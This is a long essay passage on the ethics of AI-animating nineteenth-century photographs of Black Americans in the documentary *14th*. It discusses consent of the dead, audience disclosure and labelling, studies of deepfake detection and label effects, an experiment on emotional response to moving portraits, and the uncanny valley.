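In the section of its guidelines on simulating real people, the Archival Producers Alliance says that film-makers who use generative AI to alter someone's face, body or voice should seek consent from the individuals or groups they simulate "when appropriate and relevant" (a literal translation from the French edition). According to the English wording quoted in Movieguide's *How Will GenAI Impact Documentaries?*, they should consider how to take "extra care" if the subject or an "affected individual" cannot give informed consent. The Alliance also tells them to consider cultural sensitivities and possible damage to the historical record.

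The Alliance advises extra care but stops short of a ban. It does not define extra care, so a film-maker could reasonably claim to have taken it after one serious conversation with a historian. The mention of groups matters for *14th* because a club, school or church can be consulted long after everyone in its photograph has died. "Affected individual" is also broad enough to include a living great-granddaughter of someone in the photograph.

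The Alliance also says that before simulating people, film-makers should ask whether they have made a reasonable search for primary sources showing those people in the time and place concerned. This item on its list is more awkward for DuVernay, because her team had already found such sources in the photographs. The software filled a gap only in the sense that no film of these people exists.

Extra care is much easier to recognise when the subject is alive. Jenkins told Squire that projects like *On Top* show film-makers using the tools "consentfully". Jaime, the subject of *On Top*, helped to recreate their own earlier voice and could have rejected the result after hearing it.

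### Whether the dead can be wronged

The critics' conclusion also assumes that dead people can still be disrespected. The people in the photographs will never see the film or feel embarrassed by it, and according to a view that goes back to Epicurus, nothing can be bad for a person who no longer exists.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg disagreed in *Harm to Others* (1984). He argued that harming people means setting back their interests, and that an interest is a stake in how things turn out, whether or not the person ever learns the result. If someone spreads a vicious lie about you in a distant city, it harms your interest in your good name even if you never hear of it. Feinberg saw no reason why the same lie would be harmless if it were told after your death.

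George Pitcher's "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984) argues that posthumous harm falls on the person as they were when alive, who had the interest, and not on the corpse. Pitcher denied that this requires a later event to change the past. If the world blew up during the next president's term, it would already be true in 1984 that Ronald Reagan was the second-to-last president. The explosion would make that description true without causing anything to happen to Reagan in the 1980s. Likewise, a slander in 2026 can make it true that a woman living in 1870 was going to have her good name ruined.

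Ernest Partridge had rejected an earlier version of Feinberg's view in "Posthumous Interests and Posthumous Respect" (1981). He argued that interests need someone to whom things can matter, and that no such person exists after death. He still thought we should keep promises to the dead and not lie about them, because the practice benefits the living. People make wills and care about their reputations expecting others to honour both after they die, and each betrayal gives the living less reason to expect this.

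The two sides disagree about who is wronged, but they disagree less about *14th* than one might expect. On Partridge's view, DuVernay wrongs none of the people in the photographs, but she may weaken a custom that matters to anyone now leaving thousands of photographs behind. On Feinberg's view, she could wrong a person in a photograph, but only if the animation harms an interest that person had. A man who would have been delighted to see his portrait move has lost nothing, but a man who composed his face carefully, for a reason, may have lost what he wanted from the portrait.

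Given these philosophical arguments, the critics need evidence of what the sitters wanted. For unnamed people, that evidence can only come from the photographs and the circumstances in which they were made. Those circumstances varied greatly for pictures of Black Americans from this period.

### The Zealy daguerreotypes

The worst case is a set of daguerreotypes, early photographs on silvered plates, from 1850. The Harvard zoologist Louis Agassiz toured South Carolina plantations looking for people he thought were racially "pure" Africans. He wanted evidence for polygenism, a pseudoscientific theory that the races have separate origins. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's opinion in *Tamara Lanier v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (FindLaw), he chose an enslaved man, Renty Taylor, and his daughter Delia, among others, and had J.T. Zealy photograph them from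 several angles. Renty had to undress, and Delia had to pose naked to the waist.

A researcher found the plates in an attic cabinet at a Harvard museum in 1976. Tamara Lanier grew up hearing her mother's stories of "Papa Renty", who taught himself to read and held secret Bible readings on the plantation. She wrote to Harvard in 2011 to say she was his descendant and ask how the university planned to use the pictures. She sued in 2019, alleging that Harvard had dismissed her evidence and kept using Renty's image without telling her.

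One of those uses is a good test of whether a dignified purpose makes up for missing consent. In 2017 Harvard held a conference on universities' historical ties to slavery. The organisers put Renty's face on the programme and projected it on a large screen. Lanier, who claimed him as family, was in the audience with her daughters. The caption stated that after Agassiz won acclaim, Renty "returned to invisibility", which dismayed Lanier, who had spent six years trying to tell Harvard who he was. The conference was in a good cause and Harvard had not altered the picture, but its use still insulted her. A telephone call beforehand might have prevented this.

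In 2022 the court affirmed the dismissal of her claims to the plates and of a claim for unauthorised use of a portrait, but let her pursue damages for emotional distress. "Harvard's present obligations cannot be divorced from its past abuses," the judges wrote. At that stage they had to assume that her allegations were true, and no trial ever tested them. Chief Justice Kimberly Budd wrote separately that the alleged conduct "clearly transgressed moral standards broadly adopted by archival institutions", as CommonWealth Beacon reported. According to Courthouse News, she cited the ethical principles of museum and archivist associations. Justice Elspeth Cypher went further and proposed a new legal right for cases arising from slavery.

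In the settlement of May 2025, Harvard agreed to give up the daguerreotypes and paid an undisclosed sum, though it has never confirmed that Lanier is related to Renty. *Harvard ends legal battle over early photos of enslaved people* (Willingham, 2025) quotes Lanier calling them "images taken without dignity or consent". The International African American Museum in Charleston promised to include her in decisions about how to tell their story. *Early photos of enslaved people in 1850 head home from Harvard* (WBUR, 2026) reports that the museum had the daguerreotypes by March 2026. The museum plans to preserve them and to build an exhibition around prints made from them, about the lives of the seven people Zealy photographed.

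Lanier's case against Harvard would be little help in a lawsuit over *14th*. Harvard owed Lanier a duty of care because of its own part in making the pictures and because she had come forward with documents. DuVernay's production had no part in making the photographs it animated, and neither Searles nor Castillo mentions a descendant who has complained. But descendants can hardly come forward about photographs that the production has not identified. Publishing a list of the photographs would cost Netflix almost nothing and would let families come forward as Lanier did.

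An unaltered photograph can need as much consent as an animated one, or more. Showing Zealy's plate of Delia unaltered repeats an exposure that Agassiz forced on her, and a film-maker should probably be more reluctant to do that than to add a blink to a portrait of someone who sat for it willingly.

### Portraits that people wanted

The club photographs Castillo describes look like the opposite case. People who put on their best clothes and gathered for a photographer presumably wanted others to see the result. Showing the picture in a Netflix documentary continues a use they chose, although they never consented to the documentary itself. Animating them so that they laugh departs from that use because it changes what they agreed to show. So animating a portrait that its sitters wanted does require more agreement than displaying it. The school photographs are less clear, since a teacher probably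 decided for the children.

Frederick Douglass said more than most people about what someone might want from a portrait. In 1849 he complained in his newspaper, *The North Star*, that white artists could hardly draw Black people without grossly exaggerating their features, because they worked from a theory of what a Black face looked like. In lectures during the 1860s he praised photography for making portraits affordable for ordinary people, even a servant girl earning a few shillings a week, and he sat for many photographs himself. Upworthy's *New technology shows what Frederick Douglass and Harriet Tubman looked like* says he used photographs to humanise himself and other Black people in white people's eyes.

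Douglass's complaint about the artists applies uncomfortably well to generated movement. Like them, an image-to-video model fills in expressions using general patterns of faces learned elsewhere. Douglass valued the camera because it did not do this. But he was also enthusiastic about new technology and very good at publicity, so it would be rash to say he would have hated the idea.

People have already animated photographs of Douglass. On February 25, 2021, the genealogy company MyHeritage released Deep Nostalgia, a tool that makes faces in old photographs move. It was simpler than the image-to-video models of 2026. According to the magazine Real Life, it applied a programmed series of gestures to whatever face a user uploaded, and people had even tried it on a statue of Cicero. Users animated millions of faces within about a week. Smithsonian Magazine's *New A.I. Tool Makes Historic Photos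 Move, Blink and Smile* reported that Douglass was among the favourites.

La Marr Jurelle Bruce, a professor of Black Studies at the University of Maryland, posted several of the Douglass animations and told people to brace themselves before pressing play. Bruce was delighted with one that ends in a slight smile, which "puts Mona Lisa to shame". The smile came from MyHeritage's stock of gestures, and Douglass had declined for decades to smile for photographers. Bruce knew how much Douglass cared about his image and evidently did not find the result disrespectful, but did name the software and add a caution.

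A less enthusiastic response from the African American Intellectual History Society, *Race, Digital Humanities, and New Technological Frontiers*, welcomes digital tools that help scholars recover the past but calls for vigilance about ethics and race. It repeats a colleague's warning that being able to do something doesn't mean one always should. History News Network's *Manipulating Frederick Douglass and His Historical Record* is mixed, with "manipulating" in its title but "mesmerizing" as its description of the animations. Black scholars did not all agree in 2021, and neither DuVernay nor her critics can claim to know what "the community" thinks.

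Many other users animated their own relatives. MyHeritage collected grateful posts on its blog, including one from a woman who could now see how a great-great-great-grandfather, who died in 1898, "may have looked when he smiled". Her "may" acknowledged that the animation was uncertain. Companies pick reactions that flatter their products, so these posts cannot show how most families felt. They do show descendants choosing to animate an ancestor they could name, whereas DuVernay's team made that choice for strangers.

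DuVernay's film asks viewers to see the first generation of Black citizens as people. That purpose deserves sympathy and distinguishes her from Agassiz, and she could argue that it is better than a genealogy company's. But it justifies using these particular faces only if no gentler method would have worked. The Trinidadian artist Rodell Warner also uses AI to address gaps in the record. According to Ars Electronica, Warner generates a speculative archive of photographs from the nineteenth-century Caribbean. Viewers may mistake the invented sitters for real people, but this method doesn't require changing any real person's expression.

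A bad animation also does less damage to Douglass's memory than to that of the people in DuVernay's montage, because anyone who doubts the smile can look at his many unsmiling portraits. A schoolgirl in *14th* may have left only one picture, and a viewer who doesn't know where to find it has nothing to compare with the laugh.

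## What viewers are told, and whether they can judge for themselves

DuVernay responded to critics of the animation by saying that people should see the film and decide how they feel. That is fair to ask of viewers who know which photographs her team altered. Others may be touched by a schoolgirl's laugh because they mistakenly think someone filmed it or software recovered it, and they may judge the film on that basis.

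How people feel about a shot depends partly on what they think it is, though a defender could reply that DuVernay asked only about feelings and that a shot is warm or ghoulish whoever made it. Some viewers who liked the laugh would feel cheated if they learned that a model generated it, while others wouldn't mind. Viewers can't find out which group they belong to unless they are told how the laugh was made.

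### Whether *14th* labels the animated photographs

No published account settles whether the film labels its AI-generated material. Token Runner looked for a label in reviews, the trailer and press notes up to October 28 and found no mention of one. Reviews of *14th* by Abiba Coulibaly in Sight and Sound and Monica Castillo in The A.V. Club, both from late November, criticise the animation without mentioning whether it is labelled. Any subscriber could have checked since the film began streaming on December 4, but nobody has yet reported doing so. The wording of the end credits is also unreported. Netflix's page for the film doesn't mention AI in its description, so someone who starts the film there gets no warning.

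A prominent label seems unlikely, because several critics complained about the moving faces and none mentioned a caption under them. This is weak evidence, since reviewers seldom describe captions, and they could easily have missed a disclosure in the credits.

The reviewers are also a poor guide to what an ordinary viewer would notice. DuVernay discussed the technique at the festival press conference, and headlines about it followed within hours. By November, a critic was unlikely to watch *14th* without already knowing about the AI.

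### Ways of telling an audience

Disclosure means telling viewers which images AI generated or altered. Their ability to judge those images for themselves depends largely on when they find out and whether they can match what they learn to a particular shot.

| Form of disclosure | When viewers learn of it | What they then know |
|---|---|---|
| On-screen label | During the shot | That this shot is altered, and how, if the wording is precise |
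| Tint, frame or change of picture shape | During the shot | That this shot is different, if they know what the sign means |
| Opening card | Before the film | That some shots are altered, but usually not which |
| End credits | Afterwards, if they stay | That the production used AI, and sometimes where |
| Press statement | If they happen to read it | Whatever the film-maker chose to mention |
| Switch back to the original | Whenever they like | Which picture is altered, and what the software added |

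End credits are an especially weak way to inform viewers on Netflix, which normally shrinks them and offers something else to watch. DuVernay's known disclosures are all press statements. Someone who read her remarks in The A.V. Club would know that she animated some public-domain photographs, but not which ones.

Google's Moving Archives project with the Harley-Davidson Museum offered the most informative version in July 2025. It animated photographs from the museum's archive, and visitors could "switch easily between the original archival image and the AI video", as quoted by Token Runner. This let them see exactly what the camera recorded. Cinema audiences can't switch between versions, but a director could show the untouched photograph for two seconds before it starts to move, or put the originals on a website.

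The BBC World Service used a simpler label in March 2026 for five AI-animated adaptations of *Witness History*, a series in which people recall events they lived through. It described them as "created using generative AI technology". A general label like this works well enough when the whole programme is animated. In *14th*, it would leave viewers to work out which images were generated portraits, which were layered stills, and which were ordinary photographs or news footage.

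An opening card saying that AI had animated some of the photographs would help viewers of *14th* more than viewers of many other documentaries, because no real film of Reconstruction exists. A viewer who read the card and knew a little film history could identify almost every moving portrait from the 1870s as AI-animated. The same card would help much less in a documentary about the civil rights marches of 1963, because genuine film of that period is plentiful.

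### What the rules ask for

The Archival Producers Alliance began with an argument about disclosure. Nieman Lab's *Documentary filmmakers publish new AI ethics guidelines. Are news broadcasters next?* (2024) reports that Rachel Antell, later the Alliance's co-director, was finding photographs for a historical documentary in 2023 when the directors brought her AI-generated images that looked archival, some of them showing times before cameras were common. She asked how they planned to tell the audience. As she remembers it, they answered that "this is the Wild West" and that they had no plan.

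In its guidelines, the Alliance asks productions to be open with their own teams as well as with the audience. Generated material should carry a temporary watermark during editing, and the team should keep a cue sheet, like the one productions already keep for music. According to PBS, the sheet records the prompts, software version, date, description and timecodes for each generated element. Stephanie Jenkins of the Alliance told Howzell that the sheet is needed because a documentary can take five or ten years, with the director, editors and archive researchers in different cities, and "these things can get lost". An editor who joins in the fourth year may not know that an image is AI-generated.

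The guidelines also "strongly advise filmmakers to alert and make clear to audiences their use of GenAI". They leave the method to the film-maker, but suggest captions at the bottom of the screen, watermarks, narration or a statement at the start. The Alliance's later tool kit, which Squire describes, explains how to list synthetic material in the end credits.

A production that followed this advice would end up with a list of every animated photograph, where it appears and which software animated it. The list would answer most of the open questions about *14th*. It is unknown whether DuVernay's team kept one.

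More than 50 film-makers, including Ken Burns and Michael Moore, had signed the guidelines by their launch, and the Alliance sent a copy to Netflix. The guidelines are voluntary, and directors face no penalty for ignoring them. Some broadcasters go further. Nieman Lab reports that PBS called in a September 2023 memo for labels on all AI-generated content, and that CBS News did not allow AI to recreate historical events or replace archival footage.

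Netflix has its own guidance on generative AI, which Tuchow (2025) covered that August in *Netflix releases guidelines for using generative AI in content production*. The guidance includes a chart of which uses need approval. Using AI only to come up with ideas probably doesn't, but using it for final character designs does, partly because of how audiences might see them. According to the rules quoted in TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*, productions must tell Netflix about any intended use and get written approval if generated material will appear in the finished programme.

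One passage is especially relevant to *14th*. It begins, "Audiences should be able to trust what they see and hear on screen." Under this guidance, productions should avoid material that could make people believe in events that never occurred. The example given is a fake news segment with a real journalist. That differs considerably from a smile in a school photograph, but both show a real person doing something they didn't do.

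The passage may not apply to DuVernay's film, however. Token Runner found that Netflix's page leaves documentaries to "separate, specific guidance", which it could not find published. The public therefore can't read Netflix's rule for animating a real child in a history film, although the published rules cover cases such as adding a second killer doll to *Squid Game*, which needs written approval. Those rules mostly concern what productions must tell Netflix, and the passages TV Technology quotes don't require them to tell viewers anything. If the documentary guidance has a similar approval process, Netflix probably has a written description of what DuVernay's team did.

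The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, is no stricter about disclosure to audiences. In February 2025, after a row over AI-adjusted Hungarian dialogue in *The Brutalist*, Variety reported that the Academy was considering compulsory disclosure. That April, the Academy instead adopted a rule that AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination", and that voters should consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative work. In May 2026 it added that eligible performances and screenplays must be the work of humans, and that it may ask film-makers for details of how they used AI, which would go to the Academy rather than to audiences.

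### Two earlier failures

In *Roadrunner* (2021), Morgan Neville's documentary about the chef and broadcaster Anthony Bourdain, who died in 2018, Bourdain seems to read aloud a despairing email he had sent to a friend. Helen Rosner of The New Yorker asked Neville where he had found the recording, but the voice was synthetic. Neville had commissioned it and used it for three lines that Bourdain had written but, as far as anyone knew, never recorded.

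Neville told Rosner that viewers probably wouldn't be able to identify the other lines, and added, "We can have a documentary-ethics panel about it later." He also said he had checked with Bourdain's widow and literary executor, but Ottavia Busia, who had separated from Bourdain, publicly denied giving her approval.

The words were Bourdain's own, so the invention was smaller than in many dramatised documentaries. But because Neville did not mark the three AI-voiced lines, people who heard about them afterwards had reason to doubt all of Bourdain's narration. Captions would have limited that doubt to the three lines. The same complaint came up again in 2023, when the open letter in Archival Producers Alliance's *New Documentary Filmmaker Group Calls for Industry to Establish AI Guidelines* listed undisclosed AI versions of historical voices among the practices its members had begun to see.

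Netflix had its own dispute in April 2024 over *What Jennifer Did*, about Jennifer Pan, a Canadian whom a jury had convicted of arranging an attack that killed her mother. The website Futurism noticed misshapen hands and other distortions in photographs of Pan, and concluded that AI had generated or altered them. The pictures served as evidence of her character. 404 Media's *Netflix doc What Jennifer Did uses AI images* points out that they help establish Pan as a normal, fun-loving teenager, while a school friend recalls her as "bubbly, happy, confident".

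Jeremy Grimaldi, an executive producer, told the Toronto Star that the photographs were real, that "the foreground is exactly her", and that the team had altered the backgrounds to protect whoever supplied them. He compared the work to using Photoshop and didn't directly say whether AI had been involved. Hiding a source is a good reason to alter a background, and a caption could have said so without identifying anyone. Without one, viewers had to choose between an outside website's analysis of some fingers and a producer's word. Like DuVernay, Grimaldi stressed in his defence that the person in the picture is real.

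### How well people spot generated video

Labels matter more because people, on average, can hardly recognise generated shots for themselves. Alexander Diel and colleagues, in "Human performance in detecting deepfakes" (2024), pooled 56 papers with about 86,000 participants and found that people judged videos correctly 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Many of those videos came from older software, but a newer test gave almost the same figure. For *The Turing Reel* (2026), the AI video company Runway took the first frame of real clips and had its model generate new videos from them, much as it would animate an old photograph. Roughly a thousand people then judged whether clips were real or generated. They were right about 57% of the time, and only about one in ten did clearly better than chance. Runway sells the model and profits from the impression that nobody can spot its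 work, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

Suppose a documentary contains 100 clips, 10 of them generated, and an opening card warns that some are generated without labeling which ones. A viewer who is right 57% of the time about both kinds will suspect about 6 of the generated clips and miss the other 4. The same viewer will also suspect about 39 of the 90 real clips, so about seven in eight of those suspicions will be wrong.

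Viewers of *14th* have an easier task in the montage, at least if they notice the looping gestures or know when film was invented.

### What labels do to belief

A video can influence people even when they know it is artificial. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested this in "The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings" (2026), with three experiments on 175, 275 and 223 people. Participants watched a deepfake of someone appearing to confess to wrongdoing, some after reading a warning that it was fake. When asked later about the person's guilt, many still relied on the confession, including people who said they had believed the warning.

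Viewers might therefore still believe that a particular woman was cheerful, even with a caption under the montage. The experiments were fairly small and involved a confession, which is much more striking than a smile, so the effect in a history film could be weaker. But the result is evidence against the idea that a label makes any alteration harmless.

In "Labeling AI-Generated Media Online" (2025), Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues showed social media posts to more than 7,500 Americans and found that labels made people less likely to believe the claims in the posts, whether or not those claims were accurate. That is an unwelcome side effect for a film meant to persuade people about the Constitution.

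In "Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images" (2025), a survey experiment with over 1,300 people in the United States and Europe, Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that when generated images carried labels, participants gave *more* credit to false claims that came with ordinary, unlabelled photographs. They apparently took the absence of a label as a sign that the content could be trusted. If *14th* labelled the montage but not the layered stills, viewers might reasonably conclude that nobody had altered the stills. A production that labels some of its altered images therefore has to label all of them or explain what it has left unlabelled.

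### The case against labels

Many directors dislike labels because they break the viewer's immersion. The Alliance accepts this, so its guidelines also suggest subtler signals borrowed from re-enactments. Antell told Howzell that film-makers were never going to be keen on a watermark that "visually disrupts the story". DuVernay wanted the montage to bring people closer to the past, and a notice in the corner of the screen about software would do little to help with that.

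Documentary viewers are used to reading captions. *14th* has dozens of interviewees, and films of this kind usually show each one's name and occupation on screen. A caption of the same size for a few seconds at the start of the montage would be a modest interruption. The EU's AI Act makes a similar compromise. It requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but for evidently artistic or creative works it requires only disclosure that doesn't hamper enjoyment of the work. Lawyers could dispute whether a smiling portrait from 1870 counts as a deepfake under the Act, and whether a political documentary counts as evidently artistic.

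The more serious worry is that labels cast doubt on genuine pictures. The Alliance warned in an open letter, quoted in Axios' *The fight to keep documentaries real* (2024), that "the commingling of real and unreal taints all of it". A director could argue that a label spreads the taint by reminding viewers that pictures can be fake just when they are looking at evidence. People who would rather believe that Black schools and social clubs didn't flourish after the war would welcome that excuse to doubt the evidence.

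Leaving out the label only postpones that risk. *Roadrunner* and *What Jennifer Did* were both released without one, and people found out anyway. The alteration and the failure to disclose it then both gave them reason to be suspicious. Jenkins told Nieman Lab that film-makers can lose an audience's trust "really fast", and she worried about the effect on other documentaries.

Better wording would remove some of the doubt. In a 2024 study of nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that readers rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. They traced this to readers assuming that AI had done the whole job. A viewer of *14th* who made the same assumption on seeing "AI-generated" under an image of a class of Black schoolchildren might conclude that the children never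 existed, which is a worse error than thinking somebody had filmed them. The label "Photograph, 1870s. Movement added by AI" would prevent both mistakes and takes about two seconds to read.

### When a clip leaves the film

People will watch parts of *14th* outside Netflix, as short clips on social media or perhaps in other documentaries. A clip from the middle of the film won't include the opening card or end credits, and it will include a spoken explanation only if someone happens to be giving it at that point. A tint or frame will still be visible, but someone who hasn't seen the film may take it for decoration. A caption on the shot itself lasts longest, although anyone can crop it out. Some AI companies also hide a watermark in the pixels, which viewers can't see but a researcher with the right detector can find.

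The Alliance warned in its letter that "generated material presented as 'real' in one film will be passed along" online and into other films. Documentary-makers routinely take old pictures from earlier documentaries, so a mistake in one can turn up years later in another as archive material.

The Auschwitz Memorial, which preserves the site of the Nazi camp, already has to deal with pictures posted without any explanation. In 2025 it complained about Facebook pages that posted invented portraits of victims. On July 13, 2026, it warned on X that a supposed historical photograph of the camp was "an AI hallucination". Token Runner counted 111,787 views of that warning by October 28, against 640,007 for Decider's post about the AI in *14th*, and calls the ratio "the point". The comparison is strange because Decider's post was accurate news about a film, not a fake. Judging whether corrections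 keep up with fakes would require the number of people who saw the invented photograph, which Token Runner does not give.

The invented camp picture is worse than anything reviewers describe in *14th*, since it has no original behind it and concerns a crime that some people deny. But it was easier to correct, because historians have studied the surviving photographs of Auschwitz for decades and the Memorial could say with certainty that this one was false. A clip of a laughing schoolgirl from the 1870s, separated from the film, would be harder to correct because she is a real person in a real photograph, which the production has not identified.

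## Whether movement brings viewers closer to the past

DuVernay's main reason for animating the photographs was to bring people closer to the period, and she said in October that viewers had told her it worked. "Closer" can mean that viewers feel more for the people in the photographs, that they pay more attention to the history and remember more of it, or that they come away with more accurate beliefs about it. A film can achieve one of these without the others. For example, a viewer moved to tears by a schoolgirl's animated laugh may forget what the narrator was saying and wrongly believe that the real girl laughed. Experiments support the claim about feeling, but they give little reason to expect more learning and have hardly tested accuracy.

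### Nine reviews

The warmest reviews came within a day of the premiere. Elizabeth Weitzman's *14th review* for Time Out gave the film five stars. Thomas Duffy's *Film Review* (2026) for FilmBook and Joey Magidson's *NYFF Film Review* (2026) for Awards Radar both had approving headlines. A week later, in *'14th'* for The Movie Buff, Anwar Shahadat (2026) thought the film largely succeeded in explaining the amendment, though by familiar methods. In November, Valerie Complex (2026) praised the film's ambition in *Ava DuVernay Explains What's at Stake, Then Leaves Us Hanging in '14th'* for The Nerds of Color, but wanted an answer to its closing question of what to do now. The table lists these five reviews alongside those by Coulibaly, Adlakha, Searles and Castillo.

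| Critic and outlet | Verdict on the film | Remark on the animation |
|---|---|---|
| Weitzman, Time Out | Five stars, "must-see" | None in the headline |
| Duffy, FilmBook | "An Incredible Accomplishment" | None in the headline |
| Magidson, Awards Radar | "Urgent message and warning" | None in the headline |
| Shahadat, The Movie Buff | Largely succeeds, in a traditional form | None in the account of the film's method |
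| Coulibaly, Sight and Sound | Mostly favourable | Uncanny, a "questionable attempt to bring them to life" |
| Complex, The Nerds of Color | Mixed | None in the headline |
| Adlakha, TheWrap | Mostly unfavourable, but "an important statement" | Manipulates archival images, which puts the artistic aims in doubt |
| Searles, RogerEbert.com | Unfavourable | Serves no narrative purpose |
| Castillo, The A.V. Club | C- | Depth is unnecessary, movement is dreadful |

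None of the four critics who comment on the animation reports feeling closer to the people it shows. Coulibaly's review is the most useful of the four because Coulibaly admired much of the film and so was not generally hostile to it. The *14th review* in Sight and Sound calls the photographs "haunting in their own right", even before the AI adds a different kind of uncanniness. If that is right, the still photographs already brought viewers closer to the past, as DuVernay wanted the AI to do.

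The other five headlines are weaker evidence, but they suggest how much the AI mattered to each verdict. Of the nine, only Castillo's alludes to it, with "slop-ridden", slang for full of careless AI output. Shahadat describes the film's method as experts, narration and archival material that illustrates the arguments, a description that might roughly fit a documentary made before generative AI. The dispute over the photographs has probably been more prominent in news reports than in most people's experience of the film.

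Removing the AI would not have rescued the film for those who disliked it, either. Castillo's first complaint in The A.V. Club was about structure. The amendment is a grab-bag of rules, and the film felt to her like a rushed lesson from a disorganised substitute teacher. She also objected to the stand-up comedians whose jokes separate the chapters. Adlakha found the film scattered, and Searles thought its analysis shallow and its treatment of the Supreme Court and the Democratic Party too gentle. Searles, Castillo and Coulibaly tired of the graphics. Searles, Coulibaly and Complex complained that the film urges citizens to act but doesn't tell them how.

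The critics and the festival-goers who spoke to DuVernay are not typical viewers. A larger audience has been able to see the film on Netflix since December 4, but viewing figures and audience scores could not show whether the movement brings people closer to the past. Netflix calculates a film's "views" by dividing the hours watched by the running time, so two people who each stop halfway through count as one view. An audience score rates the whole film, including its politics. Testing the effect of the movement would require showing one group the moving photographs and a similar group the still ones.

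### An experiment on moving portraits

In *How AI-animated historical photographs evoke emotional resonance*, Zhang, Li and Song (2026) of Wuhan Business University in China tested whether animating old portraits affects viewers' emotional response. They took four portraits from public-domain archives and used an AI tool called Dreamina to make the sitters blink, smile slightly and move their heads, movements similar to those Decider's reporter saw in *14th*. Students looked at either the four moving portraits or the four originals, for eight seconds each. They then rated statements such as "I feel an emotional connection with the person in the photo" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

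In the first experiment, with 197 students, those who saw moving portraits scored 5.68 on average and those who saw still ones scored 5.17. The gap is a little over half a standard deviation, which means that a randomly chosen student who saw movement would score higher than one who didn't about two times in three. The gap was the same in a second experiment, which analysed data from 208 students, with averages of 5.31 and 4.80.

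Zhang and colleagues think movement works by helping people to imagine the scene. In the second experiment they also asked how vividly students could picture the person acting or speaking. Movement raised that score by 0.41 points, and each extra point of imagery went with 0.47 points of emotional connection. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect that runs through imagination:

0.41 × 0.47 ≈ 0.19 of the total 0.51 points

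That is a bit more than a third. The calculation assumes that imagining causes feeling, but the students filled in both questionnaires one after the other, so someone who felt moved might have given high marks on both.

The third experiment is the most relevant to *14th*. The researchers prepared two versions of each portrait. One kept its grain, shadows and signs of age, and the other had smooth surfaces and modern colour. They showed 221 students one of the versions, either still or moving.

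| Version of the portrait | Still | Moving | Gain from movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain and age kept | 4.95 | 6.09 | 1.14 |
| Smoothed and coloured | 4.97 | 5.37 | 0.40 |

Smoothing and colouring the still portraits did not bring viewers closer to the past. Movement did so for both versions, but the effect was nearly three times as large when the picture still looked old. This result favours DuVernay's approach, because the photographs in *14th* are black and white and so nearer to the old-looking version.

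It is much safer to conclude that movement adds some feeling than to trust the exact gain of 1.14 points. That gain is about twice the standard deviation in those groups, an effect size psychologists rarely see, and more than double the gain in the first two experiments, which used the same kind of portrait. When the researchers tested the pictures on 80 other students, the old-looking versions scored 1.89 points higher for authenticity than the smoothed ones, but in the main experiment they scored only 0.41 points higher. It is odd that such a small difference in perceived authenticity went with such a large difference in feeling.

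### From those students to Netflix viewers

The students were young, Chinese and recruited at a university, and the paper describes the sitters in the second experiment as famous people. Viewers of *14th* are looking at strangers. That could weaken the effect, because viewers don't know the sitters' stories, or strengthen it, because movement may matter more when viewers know so little about the person. A Black American viewer whose family left no photographs from the 1870s may also respond differently from a student in Wuhan.

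The experiment's clips also differed from those in *14th*. Two people checked every animation in the experiment and removed any with distorted faces or too much movement, and each portrait moved subtly for eight seconds. The montage in *14th* includes group photographs, bigger gestures and, according to Castillo, obvious loops. The experiment shows the effect of careful animation, and DuVernay's may have been less careful. The researchers did not test a depth effect, so there is no comparable evidence for the layered stills.

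One statement on the questionnaire was about seeming to sense what the sitter was feeling. The researchers had asked Dreamina for "a small smile", so a student who agreed because the sitter smiled was responding to an emotion the researchers had chosen. That answer counts toward the closeness score, but a historian would call it a mistake about the sitter. Some of the half-point gain may come from such mistakes, and the published averages don't separate them from sympathy.

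In the third experiment, movement stirred people most when the portrait looked like a genuine record. The researchers measured authenticity partly with the statement "I believe the scenes in the photos actually happened," so the viewers whom the animation brings closest to the past may include many of those it misleads. A caption might weaken this effect by making the movement seem less authentic, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one. They recommend telling audiences that the motion is a reconstruction.

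It is uncertain how many viewers would be fooled. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed people real and AI clips, some of them of historical scenes. People recognised 79% of the AI clips made from a single image, but only 43% of those made from a written description. The 79% rate looks much better than the 57% accuracy in the tests of generated video described earlier, but these participants were also suspicious in general and took 36% of the real footage for AI. Viewers who spot the animation may still feel something. In the Wuhan experiment, movement added 0.40 points even to the smoothed and coloured portraits.

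### Why a moving face can look eerie

Castillo and Coulibaly both use the word "uncanny", which has a technical history. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people warm to a robot as it becomes more humanlike, until it is almost human and suddenly repels them. They warm to it again only once they can't tell it from a healthy person. On a graph the dip looks like a valley, and Mori drew it deeper for things that move. By his account, a still photograph of a dead woman doesn't repel viewers, but animating it moves it towards the deepest part of the valley.

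Researchers have disagreed about whether the uncanny valley exists. Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015), in *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, called the evidence inconsistent, while *Creepy cats and strange high houses* (2021) reports that more than two-thirds of studies found the effect. The dip in appeal doesn't always occur where Mori predicted. *Is it the real deal?* (2015) describes a study of still and moving computer-generated faces that ranged from cartoonish to highly realistic. People least liked the faces on the border between cartoonish and realistic, and the most realistic faces showed no such drop in appeal.

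Kätsyri and colleagues found better support for a narrower explanation, that people feel uneasy when some features of a face look human and others look artificial. An animated portrait could well have this effect, since viewers have never seen a person in a high collar in a grainy photograph move as easily as someone in a phone video.

People also read an expression as a pattern of muscles moving in a certain order, and they notice when the order is wrong. *Asynchrony enhances uncanniness in human, android, and virtual dynamic facial expressions* (2023) reports that badly timed movement made all three kinds of face eerier. In a generated smile, the mouth might start moving before the eyes, and a viewer would sense that something was wrong without being able to say what.

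*Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* (2024) shows that the quality of the motion affects how people perceive expressions. The researchers compared real videos of expressions with deepfakes and with simple morphs, in which software blends one frame into another. People found the morphs less intense and less genuine than the real videos, even though both began and ended on the same frames. The deepfakes seemed about as genuine as the real videos. However, the researchers made the deepfakes from films of the same expressions, and no such film is available for a Reconstruction portrait.

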